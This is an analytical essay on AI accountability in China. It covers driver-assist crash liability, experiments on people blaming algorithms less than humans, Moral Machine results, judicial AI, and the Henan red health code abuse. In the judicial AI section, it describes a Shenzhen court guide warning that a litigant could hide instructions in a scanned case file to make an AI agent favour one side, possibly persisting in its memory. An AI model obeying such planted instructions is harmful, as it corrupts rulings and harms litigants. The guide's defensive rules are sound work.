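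A court could avoid this result by treating the late handover as a defect in itself, or by finding that the violation began while the system was still driving. A fixed rule would be better. For crash reports, American regulators count an assistance system as involved if it was on at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. China could hold the maker responsible until the person has had, for example, ten seconds' warning. Makers would object that some dangers appear with less notice than that, but the person in the seat can't deal with those dangers either.

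### The crash that philosophers worry about

In the Tongling crash, the car detected a barrier late. The crash involved no choice between lives, unlike the moral dilemmas in the Moral Machine survey, which asked people around the world whom a driverless car should spare.

Dilemmas still come up in official thinking. In July 2025, an AI ethics subcommittee under the national science and technology ethics committee issued an ethical guideline for research on driving automation (《驾驶自动化技术研发伦理指引》). The guideline gives developers general principles that put the safety of human life first, and leaves it to the law to decide who pays.

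An engineer can use the rule that life comes first to decide that a car should wreck itself against an empty barrier to avoid a cyclist, but not to decide what it should do when hitting the barrier would kill the passenger. Sui and Grève's weights give an answer in that second case, though it is a bad one for strangers.

The draft traffic law doesn't address such choices either. It requires automated cars to pass a test of whether they follow traffic rules, which is useful for ordinary driving, but a car that crosses a solid line to avoid a child has broken a rule. Article 120 lets owners, managers and drivers ask the police to cancel a recorded violation if they acted to avoid an emergency. It doesn't mention manufacturers, who would answer for the swerve. If they can't use the same defence, they have a small reason to build cars that stay in their lane even in an emergency.

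The Xi'an Jiaotong chapter calls for closed roads, which would avoid most of this. The draft instead allows driverless cars among other traffic as long as a company answers for them. That is a reasonable exchange if the company is actually held responsible, which so far depends on untested provisions.

### What would settle the dispute

A few court judgments would help more than further argument about principles. The most useful would be a civil ruling on an assisted car in which the court identifies the defect, divides responsibility between driver and maker by percentage, and explains the division. If courts routinely assign makers 5 percent, drivers will still bear nearly all the responsibility and the September opinion will have changed little. A ruling on whether a limit disclosed in the manual can be a defect would be almost as useful, because many disputes will depend on that question.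 For automated cars, the first case in which a victim can't prove a defect will show whom judges include in "the motor vehicle side".

A full official report on the cause of the Tongling crash could have cleared up some of this, but none seems to have appeared, and what the public knows about the last seconds comes mostly from Xiaomi. Regulators could routinely publish such reports, including the times of the first warning and the handover and the car's speed at each. They could also publish crash rates per million kilometres with the system on and off, compared on the same kinds of road. Drivers do much of their assisted driving on expressways, where crashes per kilometre are rarer anyway, so a comparison that ignored road type would make the systems look safer than they are.

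Insurers' accounts may turn out to be the best evidence of whether responsibility has moved to carmakers. After paying a victim, an insurer can try to recover the money from the maker if the car was defective. Suppose insurers pay 1,000 claims for crashes under automated driving. If makers reimburse them for 700, financial responsibility has moved to the makers. If they reimburse only 20, owners are paying for the software's mistakes through their premiums, and apart from those 20 claims the makers pay only the 200-yuan fines.

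## Do people blame machines less than humans?

Ctrip's staff told hotel owners that the system had done it. If people get less angry about a harm when they learn that a machine made the decision, companies can avoid blame by handing decisions to software. Online anger at delivery platforms suggests that blaming the system often fails, but people who post about an injustice are probably angrier than most. Experiments are a fairer test because researchers can tell one group that a manager made a decision and another that an algorithm did.

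### The moral deficit effect

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) reviewed experiments of this kind in *Reactions to immoral AI decisions*. In most of them, people judged an immoral decision less harshly, felt less anger and wanted less punishment when an AI made it than when a human did. They call this the moral deficit effect.

In experiments by the psychologist Yochanan Bigman and colleagues, participants read about a technology company whose hiring process scored women lower than similarly qualified men. Those who read that an algorithm had set the scores were less outraged than those who read that a person had. The result held among technology workers recruited through five companies. Learning of the discrimination also raised people's anger at the company itself less if an algorithm was involved. This finding matters most for accountability, because most of the other experiments measure only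 reactions to the decision-maker.

Xu Liying and two colleagues found something similar when they gave 172 participants a story in which a manager or an algorithm rejected every job applicant without a master's degree, though most of the jobs didn't need one. Participants wanted less moral punishment for the algorithm than for the manager. In another experiment, students at the University of Siena chose a prison sentence of 0 to 50 years for a bomber that had killed five people. They gave fewer years when the bomber was a robot than when it was a human.

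The review attributes the effect to how people see a machine's mind. It distinguishes agency (reasoning and acting on intentions) from experience (feeling), as Liao Beishui also does. People see a baby as high in experience and low in agency, and a healthy adult as high in both. They see machines as having some agency, though less than an adult, and very little experience. An algorithm that rejects women therefore seems neither to have meant harm nor to understand what rejection feels like. These beliefs can affect blame whether or not philosophers would agree with them.

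If the explanation is right, making a machine seem more like a person should make people blame it more. Xu's team found that participants who believed an algorithm had free will wanted to punish it about as much as a human. In another study, 100 people experienced a staged crash in a driving simulator. They held a car with human features more responsible than an ordinary car. But the ordinary car didn't drive itself, so the difference may have come from the other car's autonomy rather than its human features.

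### The 2026 experiments

In *Moral deficiency in AI decision-making* (*Acta Psychologica Sinica*, 2026), Hu, Li and colleagues tested the explanation in five studies with a total of nearly 1,200 participants recruited on Chinese online platforms.

In the first study, 176 people with an average age of 24 read three stories. In one, a firm screened out applicants from less prestigious universities. In another, over 80 percent of the employees a firm laid off were older than 35. In the third, a firm promoted almost no women. A human resources manager made the decision in half the versions of the stories, and an algorithm made it in the other half. Participants answered 15 questions on a seven-point scale, and their average score was about 5.2 for the manager and 4.3 for the algorithm. The gap, roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, is fairly large for an experiment of this kind.

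Participants rated discrimination by the algorithm half a point less wrong than discrimination by a human, but their anger and willingness to act were each more than a point lower in response to the algorithm. They apparently recognised its discrimination as wrong but felt less moved to do something about it. That weaker reaction would help a company that fears petitions and boycotts.

Two further experiments, with 232 and 200 people, were meant to change how participants saw the machine's mind. An earlier version of the paper, *The Moral Deficiency Effect of Artificial Intelligence Decision-Making* (2025), describes the materials. Some participants read that the chatbot Claude 3 seemed to be aware of itself and wanted more freedom, which was meant to raise perceived agency. Others read about AI systems with emotions close to a human's, which was meant to raise perceived experience. The control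 groups read about the history of machines or chairs. Everyone then judged a hiring process that scored women lower than men.

A final experiment, with 213 people, compared four texts: a neutral one, one in which an AI introduced itself as "your intelligent driving partner Luyao", one that praised AI as objective and fair, and one that did both. The table gives average scores for how strongly people reacted morally.

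| What the text tried to raise | Human decision, neutral text | AI decision, neutral text | AI decision, persuasive text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived agency | 5.60 | 4.79 | 5.30 |
| Perceived experience | 5.12 | 4.11 | 4.89 |
| Human likeness | no human group | 3.55 | 5.07 |
| Expectations of AI | no human group | 3.55 | 4.85 |
| Both human likeness and expectations | no human group | 3.55 | 5.64 |

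The first two rows are good evidence that beliefs about a machine's mind affect reactions to it, since a short text closed 63 percent of the gap in the agency experiment and 77 percent in the experience experiment. The other three are harder to interpret because their experiment had no human group and so can't show that the gap disappeared. Its neutral score of 3.55 is also far below the 4.79 and 4.11 in the earlier experiments, which used the same hiring story. Part of the improvement may therefore come from an unusually forgiving control group.

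It is also unclear whether perceived agency and perceived experience have separate effects. In a survey of 376 people, Hu and colleagues found that the two perceptions were strongly correlated (0.83). They attribute about half of the indirect effect to each, but with so much overlap, the split could easily have been different.

Even if these methods work, they may not help victims much. A company that gives its hiring software a friendly voice and a name like "Luyao" could draw anger towards the software and away from the executives who bought it. Hu and colleagues partly concede this in their review, writing that people must also react more strongly to the designers, developers and companies.

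### When people blamed the AI more

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023) got a different result using the trolley problem in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone switches it to a side track, where it will kill one. In the first experiment, 195 undergraduates read that either a railway worker or an AI program had faced this choice and had or hadn't thrown the switch. They gave the AI an average of 44 points of blame out of 100 and the human 32. Whether the agent was human or AI explained about 5 percent of the variation, a modest effect. It made no difference whether the AI had thrown the switch.

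In a second experiment, 194 students read the footbridge version, in which the only way to save the five is to push someone off a bridge into the trolley's path. They blamed pushing much more than standing by, and blamed humans and AI equally. In a third experiment, 236 students read both the trolley and footbridge stories. The extra blame for the AI in the trolley story shrank from 12 points to under 4 and was no longer statistically significant, although students still found the AI's behaviour there less permissible than the human's. The evidence that people blame AI more comes mainly from the first experiment.

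The paper doesn't name the country where the students lived. *New scientific findings highlight the complexity of moral judgments of AI agents* (Hedrih, 2023) places the research in China. That fits the other evidence, since the authors work at Wuhan University and Tsinghua University and the students took part for course credit. Hedrih's article also reports more blame for the AI in the third experiment, but the paper's figures don't support this.

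Both results came from Chinese participants, so a difference between Chinese and Western culture can't explain why the two papers disagree. The psychologist Yu Feng worked on both.

### Why the results conflict

The kind of harm may explain the difference, since the 2026 experiments are about discrimination and the trolley experiments are about death. But the students in Siena were lenient to a robot that had killed five people, so people can still blame machines less when someone dies.

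Motive is a better explanation. A manager who rejects women may be prejudiced and a bomber presumably wants to kill, so people have a reason to be angrier with them than with a machine. Bigman's team found that people saw less discriminatory motive in the algorithm, which helped explain their weaker outrage. A railway worker at the switch has no bad motive, so people don't have that reason to blame him more than a machine. People may also object to a machine making such a choice at all, which would explain why the students blamed it whichever way it chose. But motive doesn't explain another experiment in the review, in which people held a robot pharmacist less responsible than a human one for the same wrong prescription, although neither had meant any harm.

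The studies also measure different things. Hu and colleagues combined judgement, anger and willingness to act into one score, while the trolley experiments used separate sliders for morality, permissibility, wrongness and blame. Some of the machine's low scores may reflect how odd it seems to punish software, and a person who sees no point in sending a robot to prison hasn't necessarily excused what it did. Even the separate sliders gave inconsistent results, since the AI was rated worse on blame in the first trolley experiment and on permissibility in the third.

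Expectations probably matter too. The review cites a study in which 284 people blamed an AI driver more than a human driver for a traffic accident, and other studies with similar results. People expect automated cars to be much safer than human drivers, so a crash disappoints them more. The text praising AI as fair similarly made its unfairness more disappointing. If high expectations increase blame, carmakers that advertise "smart driving" may face more of it after a crash. However, nobody had promised the students anything about the AI at the switch, so disappointment is a weaker explanation there.

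People may instead blame whoever carries out the harmful act. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) tested this with a story about hacking in which the human and the AI swapped roles. When the AI had a medium level of agency, participants put more blame on whichever one did the hacking. Many experiments compare a human with an AI in the same role, but companies rarely give the two the same role. For example, an algorithm may rank job applicants while an employee sends the rejections, and the employee might then get most of the blame.

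### Where the machine's share of blame goes

Chinese courts can't order an AI to pay damages, so any blame people assign to it must be reassigned or dropped. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to that blame in an experiment with 199 American mock jurors. Each juror read two of four invented cases, such as one in which an AI system deleted a company's files, and divided the fault by percentage. After learning that an AI can't legally be at fault, the jurors divided it again among the victim, the user and the provider.

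Among the 190 jurors whose answers passed the attention checks, 36 percent gave the AI some fault in at least one case. Three of the jurors happened to start from the same division in a case about a leaked manuscript, but they moved the AI's 15 percent in very different ways:

| Division of fault | Victim | Provider | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
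| One juror's second division | 10% | 55% | 35% | excluded |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | excluded |
| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | excluded |

The first of these jurors assigned the AI's fault to the provider. The second raised everyone's share proportionally. The third was lenient toward the provider and raised the victim's share from 10 to 25 percent. If the victim had lost US$100,000 and the court deducted her share of fault, that increase would cost her US$15,000.

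In 73 percent of the 97 verdicts that blamed the AI, some of the AI's share went to the victim or the user. Much of that was proportional scaling, a reasonable way to divide what is left. Under a stricter test that allows for scaling, the figure was 27 percent. Jurors who blame the machine therefore often spare the company without meaning to, although most jurors in the experiment never blamed the machine.

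The experiment also casts some doubt on whether perceived agency and experience affect blame. Jurors who saw more of either in the AI they used every day were only slightly more likely to blame the AI in the cases, with correlations of 0.12 and 0.11. But two thirds of them rated AI's capacity for pleasure and pain at zero, which left little variation in that rating. The Chinese experiments used a text to change people's beliefs, which is a stronger test of whether those beliefs matter.

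The participants were American volunteers with no lawyers or other jurors to argue with. Chinese judges, who have to give written reasons for their decisions, may be less prone to this. The result still supports rules that assign responsibility to the provider in advance, as primary responsibility does.

### What the Moral Machine found in China

The Moral Machine survey measured people's views on whom a self-driving car should spare, not on who deserves the blame afterwards. People often use it to support cultural explanations of Chinese attitudes to machines.

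*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected nearly 40 million decisions from 2.3 million people through an online game. Each session showed 13 accidents in which a driverless car had to kill one group or another. The study varied nine factors, including age, number of lives and whether pedestrians were crossing legally, and measured how much each changed a character's chance of survival. Worldwide, being young rather than old raised that chance by 49 percentage points.

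They sorted 130 countries into Western, Eastern and Southern clusters. Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save* gives China's rank among 117 countries on four of the preferences:

- sparing the young: 115th
- sparing more lives: 113th
- sparing people who obey the law: 9th
- sparing pedestrians over passengers: 116th

These ranks are easy to misread. MIT News reported that the Eastern cluster had a "less pronounced" tendency to favour the young, which means it still favoured them. Quartz and *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* both wrongly suggest that people in the cluster prefer to save the old. Scores can be misread in the same way. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) lists China at 0.21 and the United States at 0.68 for sparing more lives, and China at 0.10 and the United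 States at 0.63 for sparing the young. A score of 0 marks the country with the weakest preference and doesn't mean that people there are indifferent.

The Eastern cluster isn't very uniform either. Japan ranked first for sparing pedestrians and China second to last, so "Confucian values" can't easily explain both results. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* supports the Japanese result with a survey in which Japanese respondents gave pedestrians much higher priority than British ones did. China's low rank fits Sui and Grève's finding that few buyers would accept a car that sacrificed a relative for strangers.

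The biggest weakness is the sample. The players were volunteers who had come across a foreign website and chose to keep playing. Only about a fifth of them answered the questions about age, income and education. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* kept only people who had answered all 13 dilemmas and hadn't played more than once, which left 51,122 out of 1.3 million. A large sample reduces random error but doesn't correct for who chose to play, and farmers in Gansu, for example, were probably underrepresented. The game also forced a choice between two outcomes, so someone who thought a car should ignore age had no direct way to express it.

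Answers also depend on how the question is worded. *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (Sui, 2023) reports that, among 460 people surveyed in China, preferences about how cars should be designed differed significantly from preferences about which car to buy. A country's rank on the Moral Machine therefore reflects only one version of its people's views.

### Comparing cultures, and language models

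Later research on people supports a modest cultural difference. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, based on 70,000 participants, found that people everywhere ranked three trolley cases in the same order. They accepted throwing the switch most readily and pushing someone off the bridge least readily. Countries differed in how readily people accepted any sacrifice. Acceptance was higher where people can more easily leave old relationships and form new ones, and this link was especially strong within Asia. This may be because people who can't easily change friends or neighbours have more to lose by looking ruthless.

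*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* repeated an experiment in Mandarin with Chinese participants to compare them directly with Western ones. The dilemmas didn't involve AI, so the comparison can't show whether either group is more lenient to machines. The best cross-cultural evidence on that question is a study cited in the 2024 review, in which participants from Asia, Africa and the Americas judged more than 30 immoral decisions. Participants in all three regions thought the AI less wrong and less blameworthy than a human. Studies that directly compare how much Chinese and Western people blame AI seem to be rare.

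Researchers have also put these dilemmas to language models. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (2024) told models, in Chinese and several other languages, that they were self-driving cars and had to choose between two accidents. The 2026 robot audit adapted the dilemmas to situations where nobody dies, and used the Moral Machine scores for China, the United States, Japan and Mexico as benchmarks. Those scores come from volunteers, so a model could match China's score perfectly and still not reflect the views of most Chinese people.

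Changing the language of the prompt also doesn't show how Chinese and Western models differ. An American model's answers in Chinese may reflect its Chinese training data, its American developer's safety training, or both. To separate these influences, researchers would have to give the same dilemmas to Chinese and American models in both languages, and repeat each one many times because answers vary. Even those results wouldn't show whom people blame, because they would only measure how models answer.

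### An experiment that could settle it

A better experiment would change only who made the decision and keep the company, the harm and the profit the same. Half the participants would live in China and half in the United States, with a mix of ages and education closer to each country's population. Within each country, half would read that an employee made the decision and half that an AI did. If leniency differed between the two countries by a fifth of a standard deviation, researchers would need roughly 800 people in each of the four groups, or 3,200 in total, to detect it. Each person should read only one story, because the third trolley experiment suggests that one dilemma can affect the answer to the next.

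Testing discrimination, a car crash and a false criminal record would take three times as many people, but it would show whether the kind of harm affects blame. The researchers should also vary whether the employee has a bad motive. Another group could read about an employee who only approves the AI's recommendations, as happens in many companies.

Participants would say separately how wrong the decision was, how angry they felt at the decision-maker and at the company, and how much the company should pay the victim. The Chinese questionnaire couldn't simply ask about 责任, because some people would read it as guilt and others as liability. Participants could also give part of their own fee to a victims' fund, because answering with a slider costs them no money.

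The most important result is how much money people demand from the company. If they are less angry at the AI but still demand the same 100,000 yuan from its owner, the moral deficit effect does victims little financial harm. But if they demand only 70,000 yuan when software made the decision, the company saves 30,000 yuan each time it successfully blames the software.

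## Does accountability reach the state's own automated decisions?

A company that blames its software still has to answer to regulators and courts, but it is less clear who can contradict a government office that does the same. In April 2022, someone complained that the city of Ningguo, in Anhui province, had turned their health code red. These phone codes controlled who could enter public places during the Covid-19 pandemic. Ningguo's data bureau (2022) replied that a national system, not the city, had automatically assigned the red code. The bureau did find that the code had turned red because the person had taken a train with an infected passenger on board.

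China's AI rules deal much more with the duties of companies than with those of city governments, courts or the police. Separate rules, which vary widely in strength, cover some of the state's own decisions.

### Judges and their software

Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Judicial Fields* (2022) bars AI from replacing a judge's decision, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and whoever decides the case is responsible for the decision. Users may refuse AI assistance or stop using it at any time. The court's president, Zhang Jun, told the NPC in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

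The permitted uses are still broad. Software may help review evidence, find similar cases and draft documents (Article 8). It may also warn when a judgment deviates from the usual outcome (Article 10). Such warnings could expose bribery, but they also give judges who have done nothing wrong a reason to stay close to that outcome.

Article 6 requires that oversight bodies be able to examine and test the systems, but it doesn't require judges to tell the parties when software drafted a ruling. Xiamen's maritime court, by contrast, required lawyers in 2025 to fully disclose their use of AI, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice. The institute also notes that China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings and no mandatory training for people who use AI in them.

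Many courts already have such tools. Zheng Xi (2025), a law professor at Beijing Foreign Studies University, lists systems in Shanghai, Beijing, Jiangsu, Hebei and Chongqing, and a platform in Zhuhai that runs on a language model trained by a local court. Zheng argues that the technology companies involved effectively take part in judging. For example, a supplier that decides which earlier cases count as "similar" can influence a ruling without appearing in court.

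Shenzhen's courts introduced an AI system in 2023 that helps with filing, document review, hearings and drafting. China Daily (2025) reported that the system cut the time needed to prepare a document from an hour to under five minutes. A judge who prepares six documents a day would save about five and a half hours. The parties benefit if the judge spends that time reading case files, but if the court assigns more cases instead, the judge may sign drafts that nobody has checked properly. No published data seem to show which has happened.

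### The risk of a hollow judge

In May 2026 Shenzhen's intermediate court and three research institutions published *司法领域智能体技术应用指南*, a guide to software agents in judicial work. An agent plans its own steps towards a goal and can call on other programs. The guide's main warning is that core judicial power could be "hollowed out" (空心化). A judge might tell an agent to "generate the judgment", or hand over the review of evidence. An automated process would then decide the case, and the judge would sign the result.

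The guide also warns that a litigant could attack the agent through the case file, for example by hiding an instruction in a scanned document that tells any AI reading it to favour one side. If the agent keeps a long-term memory, that instruction could affect later cases too. Statutes that an AI made up could enter the same way.

In response, the guide sets four prohibitions:

- Courts may not hand decisions to an agent. The system must block requests for a suggested verdict, and a judge must confirm every key step.
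- They may not feed it unchecked data. In principle, this includes raw case documents.
- They may not let it use tools that the court hasn't approved, or create its own.
- They may not bypass limits on its network access, permissions and data. The system must log everything the agent does.

These rules are sensible, and the Shenzhen court has had several years of practice to base them on. But the guide isn't binding, and a judge can confirm a step without thinking about it. The logs could reveal this, for example by showing that a judge approved a 40-page summary of the evidence in nine seconds, but the guide doesn't give the losing party a right to see them.

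Judges also answer to their superiors. According to the Supreme People's Court's 2026 work report, court presidents and division heads read and checked 14.163 million cases in 2025, equal to about 39 percent of the cases courts closed. These checks may catch a careless AI draft, but they also mean that the person who "decides and answers" often doesn't have the final say.

### When a camera issues the fine

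The clearest limits on automated government decisions are in a 2021 revision of an ordinary statute, which China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) gives in English. Suppose a traffic camera photographs a car crossing a solid line. Before the police can fine the driver, they have to meet several conditions:

1. The camera must have passed a legal and technical review. The police must also have marked it clearly and published its location (Article 41).
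2. Someone must review the picture. The police can't use an unreviewed picture as evidence (Article 41).
3. The police must tell the driver the facts, the reasons and the legal basis before they decide (Article 44).
4. They must hear the driver's defence and may not increase the fine because the driver argued (Article 45).

If officials refuse to listen, they may not impose the penalty (Article 62). These are stronger protections than most customers have against a company's algorithm. The review is the weak point, because the law doesn't specify how carefully anyone must look at the picture.

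Pollution sensors monitor factories in a similar way. *Legal Issues in Administrative Law Enforcement of Automatic Environmental Monitoring in China* (Zhao, 2024) finds that the rules are fragmented and says human "double review" is necessary because the data can be distorted. Because outside contractors are also involved, a false reading may be the fault of the factory or the contractor, or the sensor may have malfunctioned.

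All of these protections apply only to penalties. A red health code can keep someone at home for two weeks, which is worse than a 200-yuan fine, but officials treated it as a disease-control measure. A police watchlist can likewise lead officers to stop a person repeatedly without anyone imposing a penalty.

### What the data and AI rules leave out

The Personal Information Protection Law binds the state. The National People's Congress included a section on state organs, and the law firm Linklaters notes that the law covers government data processing, except for official statistics and archives where other laws apply. In principle, if a welfare office's software rejects a claim, the applicant can ask for an explanation under Article 24.

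In practice the state faces fewer limits than a company on how it handles personal data. It doesn't need consent for processing that its legal duties require, and it doesn't have to notify people if notice would impede those duties (Article 35). The police could use the notice exception for almost any watchlist. The penalties also differ. A company that gravely misuses data risks a heavy fine, while under Article 68 a state organ's superior or a data-protection authority orders it to correct the problem, and the staff responsible face discipline.

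The generative AI measures cover even less of government, because they apply only to services offered to the public. A city's public chatbot would presumably fall under them, but a court's internal drafting tool or a police program that summarises case files would not. The measures also don't cover software that only assigns a score or a colour, because it isn't generative AI.

### The red codes in Henan

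The best-documented abuse of an automated system by Chinese officials began with a banking scandal. On 18 April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province shut down their online services, and depositors couldn't withdraw their savings. Many planned to gather in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, on 13 June. Caixin's *Red Flag in Henan's Bogus Red Health Codes* (2022) describes how their Covid health codes turned red when they arrived, or while they were still planning the trip. A red code meant quarantine and no public transport, which made it an effective way to stop a protest.

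Depositors complained online and to journalists. A city hotline employee blamed an error in the "Big Data" database, according to Fortune (2022). This was hard to believe, since the people affected were customers of the same four troubled banks. Lawyers quoted in Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Slam Gov't Response to Red Health Code Saga* (2022) said that using health codes for anything beyond pandemic control was illegal. Even a former editor of Global Times, a nationalist newspaper, warned that such manipulation would reduce public support for the system.

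Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors opened an investigation on 17 June and announced the result five days later. Two officials at the city's epidemic command centre, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, had decided to give the depositors red codes, and three others had carried out the decision. The codes of 1,317 depositors turned red. Of these depositors, 446 were in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022).

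China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* lists the punishments:

| Person | Position | Punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of the centre's social governance department | Dismissed from Party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Deputy head of the department | Serious Party warning and demotion |
| Chen Chong and Zhao Yong | Officials responsible for social stability and health codes | Serious demerit for Chen, demerit for Zhao |
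| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of a local big-data company | Demerit |

A demerit lasts 12 months, during which an official can't be promoted or get a pay rise. That is a light punishment for helping to restrict the movements of hundreds of people. The inspectors called the case a typical abuse of power, which can be a crime in China, but they announced no criminal charges and didn't explain how the officials had obtained the banks' customer data. In Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*, the Shanghai lawyer Chen Zhi called the result an "intra-party punishment" and said any legal accountability would depend on further investigation.

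In July some depositors' codes turned red again. Global Times' *Authority in C.China Henan cites 'switch of systems'* reported that officials attributed this to a change of systems. That explanation may have been true this time, but depositors had little reason to believe it and no way to check.

In the Henan case, the software carried out orders, and inspectors named the people who had given them in less than a week. The "database error" explanation had hidden those people for only a few days, so there was hardly a responsibility gap.

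### Answering upward and answering to citizens

Discipline makes officials accountable to their superiors. In Henan it was fast, and the depositors didn't have to prove who had changed their codes. But the superiors also decided what the offence was. The inspectors faulted Feng and Zhang for acting "without authorization" and for damaging the standing of the health-code rules. Those findings leave open whether the red codes would have been acceptable if the provincial leadership had approved them.

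Accountability to citizens means that a person can make an official explain a decision, and perhaps obtain compensation for it, even if the official's superiors don't want to pursue the matter. If a depositor lost 3,000 yuan in wages because of a red code, Feng's dismissal doesn't repay her, but a court could declare the code unlawful and order compensation.

One Zhengzhou resident, surnamed Xie, did sue the provincial health commission after her health code turned yellow and kept her from a hearing about the demolition of her house, according to Caixin's *Henan Resident Sues Health Authorities Alleging Health Code Abuse* (2022). The outcome doesn't seem to have been reported, though a reasoned judgment would have shown whether citizens can challenge a code at all.

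Other decisions are harder to challenge. Under the Supreme People's Court's 2018 interpretation of the Administrative Litigation Law, citizens can't sue over what the police do under express powers in criminal procedure law, over internal steps without outside legal effect, or over how a superior supervises a subordinate. A police department could argue that a risk score is only an internal step, even if the score is why officers keep stopping the same man at the station. Citizens also can't sue over how officials register or forward a petition, so they can't use a lawsuit to advance a stalled complaint.

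Feng was also a senior official of the city's political and legal affairs commission, the Party body that oversees local courts and police. A depositor who sued in Zhengzhou might therefore not have had an independent judge.

### Does the system correct itself?

Officials say that discipline, petitions and lawsuits together catch abuse. The Henan case supports the claim about discipline, and the Ningguo caller got a specific answer within days. Lawsuits are common too, with courts closing 736,700 administrative cases in 2025, about 9 percent more than the year before, according to the work report. In one, judges cancelled a local government's decision to give a single company the right to run shared electric bikes. The Supreme People's Court also plans further reforms to have higher courts, or courts elsewhere, hear some administrative cases, which would help limit local influence.

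The total is weaker evidence than it looks because it includes disputes over land, permits and many other matters. It doesn't show how many cases concerned an automated decision or how many citizens won.

Critics reply that the most powerful systems escape independent review. MERICS argued in 2021 that China's data rules restricted companies but left the government nearly free to collect and use citizens' data for public security and law enforcement. It pointed to mass surveillance and the profiling of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in the Xinjiang region. MERICS explained that the Party leadership sees no contradiction in this because it ranks security and stability above individual privacy. On that view, a surveillance system that keeps order is working as intended, and a lawsuit against it can look like a threat to that order.

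Liu (2022), in *Judicial Artificial Intelligence*, makes a related criticism of Shanghai's "206" system, which assists with criminal cases. A criminal trial is supposed to balance prosecution and defence before a neutral judge. Liu worries that AI strengthens the state's side, and proposes disclosing the algorithms and using AI to help defendants as well.

Defendants can contest the evidence at trial, as officials can point out, but someone whom the police flag and follow but never charge doesn't get a trial. The official case is fairly convincing for traffic fines, which come with a picture and a right to object. It is much less convincing for watchlists, because people who don't know they are listed can't complain.

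### What evidence would decide it

The most direct evidence would be a count of lawsuits over automated government decisions, including how many the courts accepted, how many the citizens won and what they received. Researchers could attempt part of this count now, because Chinese courts put 10.979 million judgments online in 2025. The count would miss cases that courts refused to accept or didn't publish, which may be the most sensitive ones.

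Human review would be easy to test. A city could add 100 clearly wrong pictures to the queue at a traffic-police office and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 95, Article 41 is working, but if they reject only ten, most drivers are in effect being fined without human review. Courts could run the same test by planting errors in AI-drafted judgments.

For policing, an outside body would need access to the watchlists and the power to publish its findings, including how often the software flagged the wrong person. It would also help to know how often inspectors punish misuse of these systems when no journalist has written about it, because most people on a watchlist will never get the national media coverage that the depositors in Henan got within days.

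## How far Chinese and Western framings differ

On paper, China's AI rules for companies in some ways protect individuals more than Western rules do. A shopper in Shanghai has a stronger claim against a personalised price than a shopper in Paris, and most Americans have no right to a human review when software rejects their loan application. The common explanation that China cares about harmony and social order while the West cares about individual rights therefore fits these rules much less well than it fits China's weak checks on police watchlists.

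Western legal systems also differ from one another. The European Union (EU) writes broad statutes that apply before anything goes wrong, while the United States relies mostly on lawsuits afterwards and on a growing number of state laws. EU law is closer to Chinese law than to American law in what it lets people demand after an automated decision.

### European and American law at the end of 2026

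The EU's AI Act of 2024 sorts AI systems by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and puts heavy duties on "high-risk" systems in areas such as hiring, lending and policing. Most of those duties should have started in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The timetable is now:

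- February 2025: the first bans
- August 2025: duties for developers of general-purpose models
- 2 December 2026: a ban on AI systems for making realistic sexual images of real people without consent, or child abuse material
- 2 December 2027: high-risk duties in areas such as hiring, lending and policing
- 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for AI in regulated products such as medical devices
- 2 August 2030: the deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use

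The EU's AI Act doesn't compensate victims, but a separate AI Liability Directive would have helped them sue. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, it would have let courts demand evidence from AI companies and, under certain conditions, presume that the company's fault caused the harm. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it didn't expect governments to agree on it. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the Commission had announced the plan to withdraw it just after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised European AI rules in Paris, though the proposal was already in trouble.

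The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes companies strictly liable for defective software, including AI that customers use over the internet. It covers products that go on the market after 8 December 2026, but each country must first write it into national law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had done so, while Spain and four others had made no visible progress. In a country that misses the deadline, victims generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

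The United States has no general federal AI statute. Sarah Zhao notes that it has no nationwide standard for AI injuries either, so courts apply existing state law case by case. In March 2026, for example, a California jury found Meta negligent in designing Instagram and liable for harm to a young user.

Three US states have passed laws on the most powerful "frontier" models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028. These laws are mainly about disasters and offer no remedy to someone whom a chatbot falsely calls a thief. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over US$1 billion in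 damage, in a single incident.

The federal government is also trying to limit state laws. Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation China Sets 24 Civil Liability Rules*, describes a December 2025 order that directs the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state laws, and a task force that challenges them in court.

### Five questions compared

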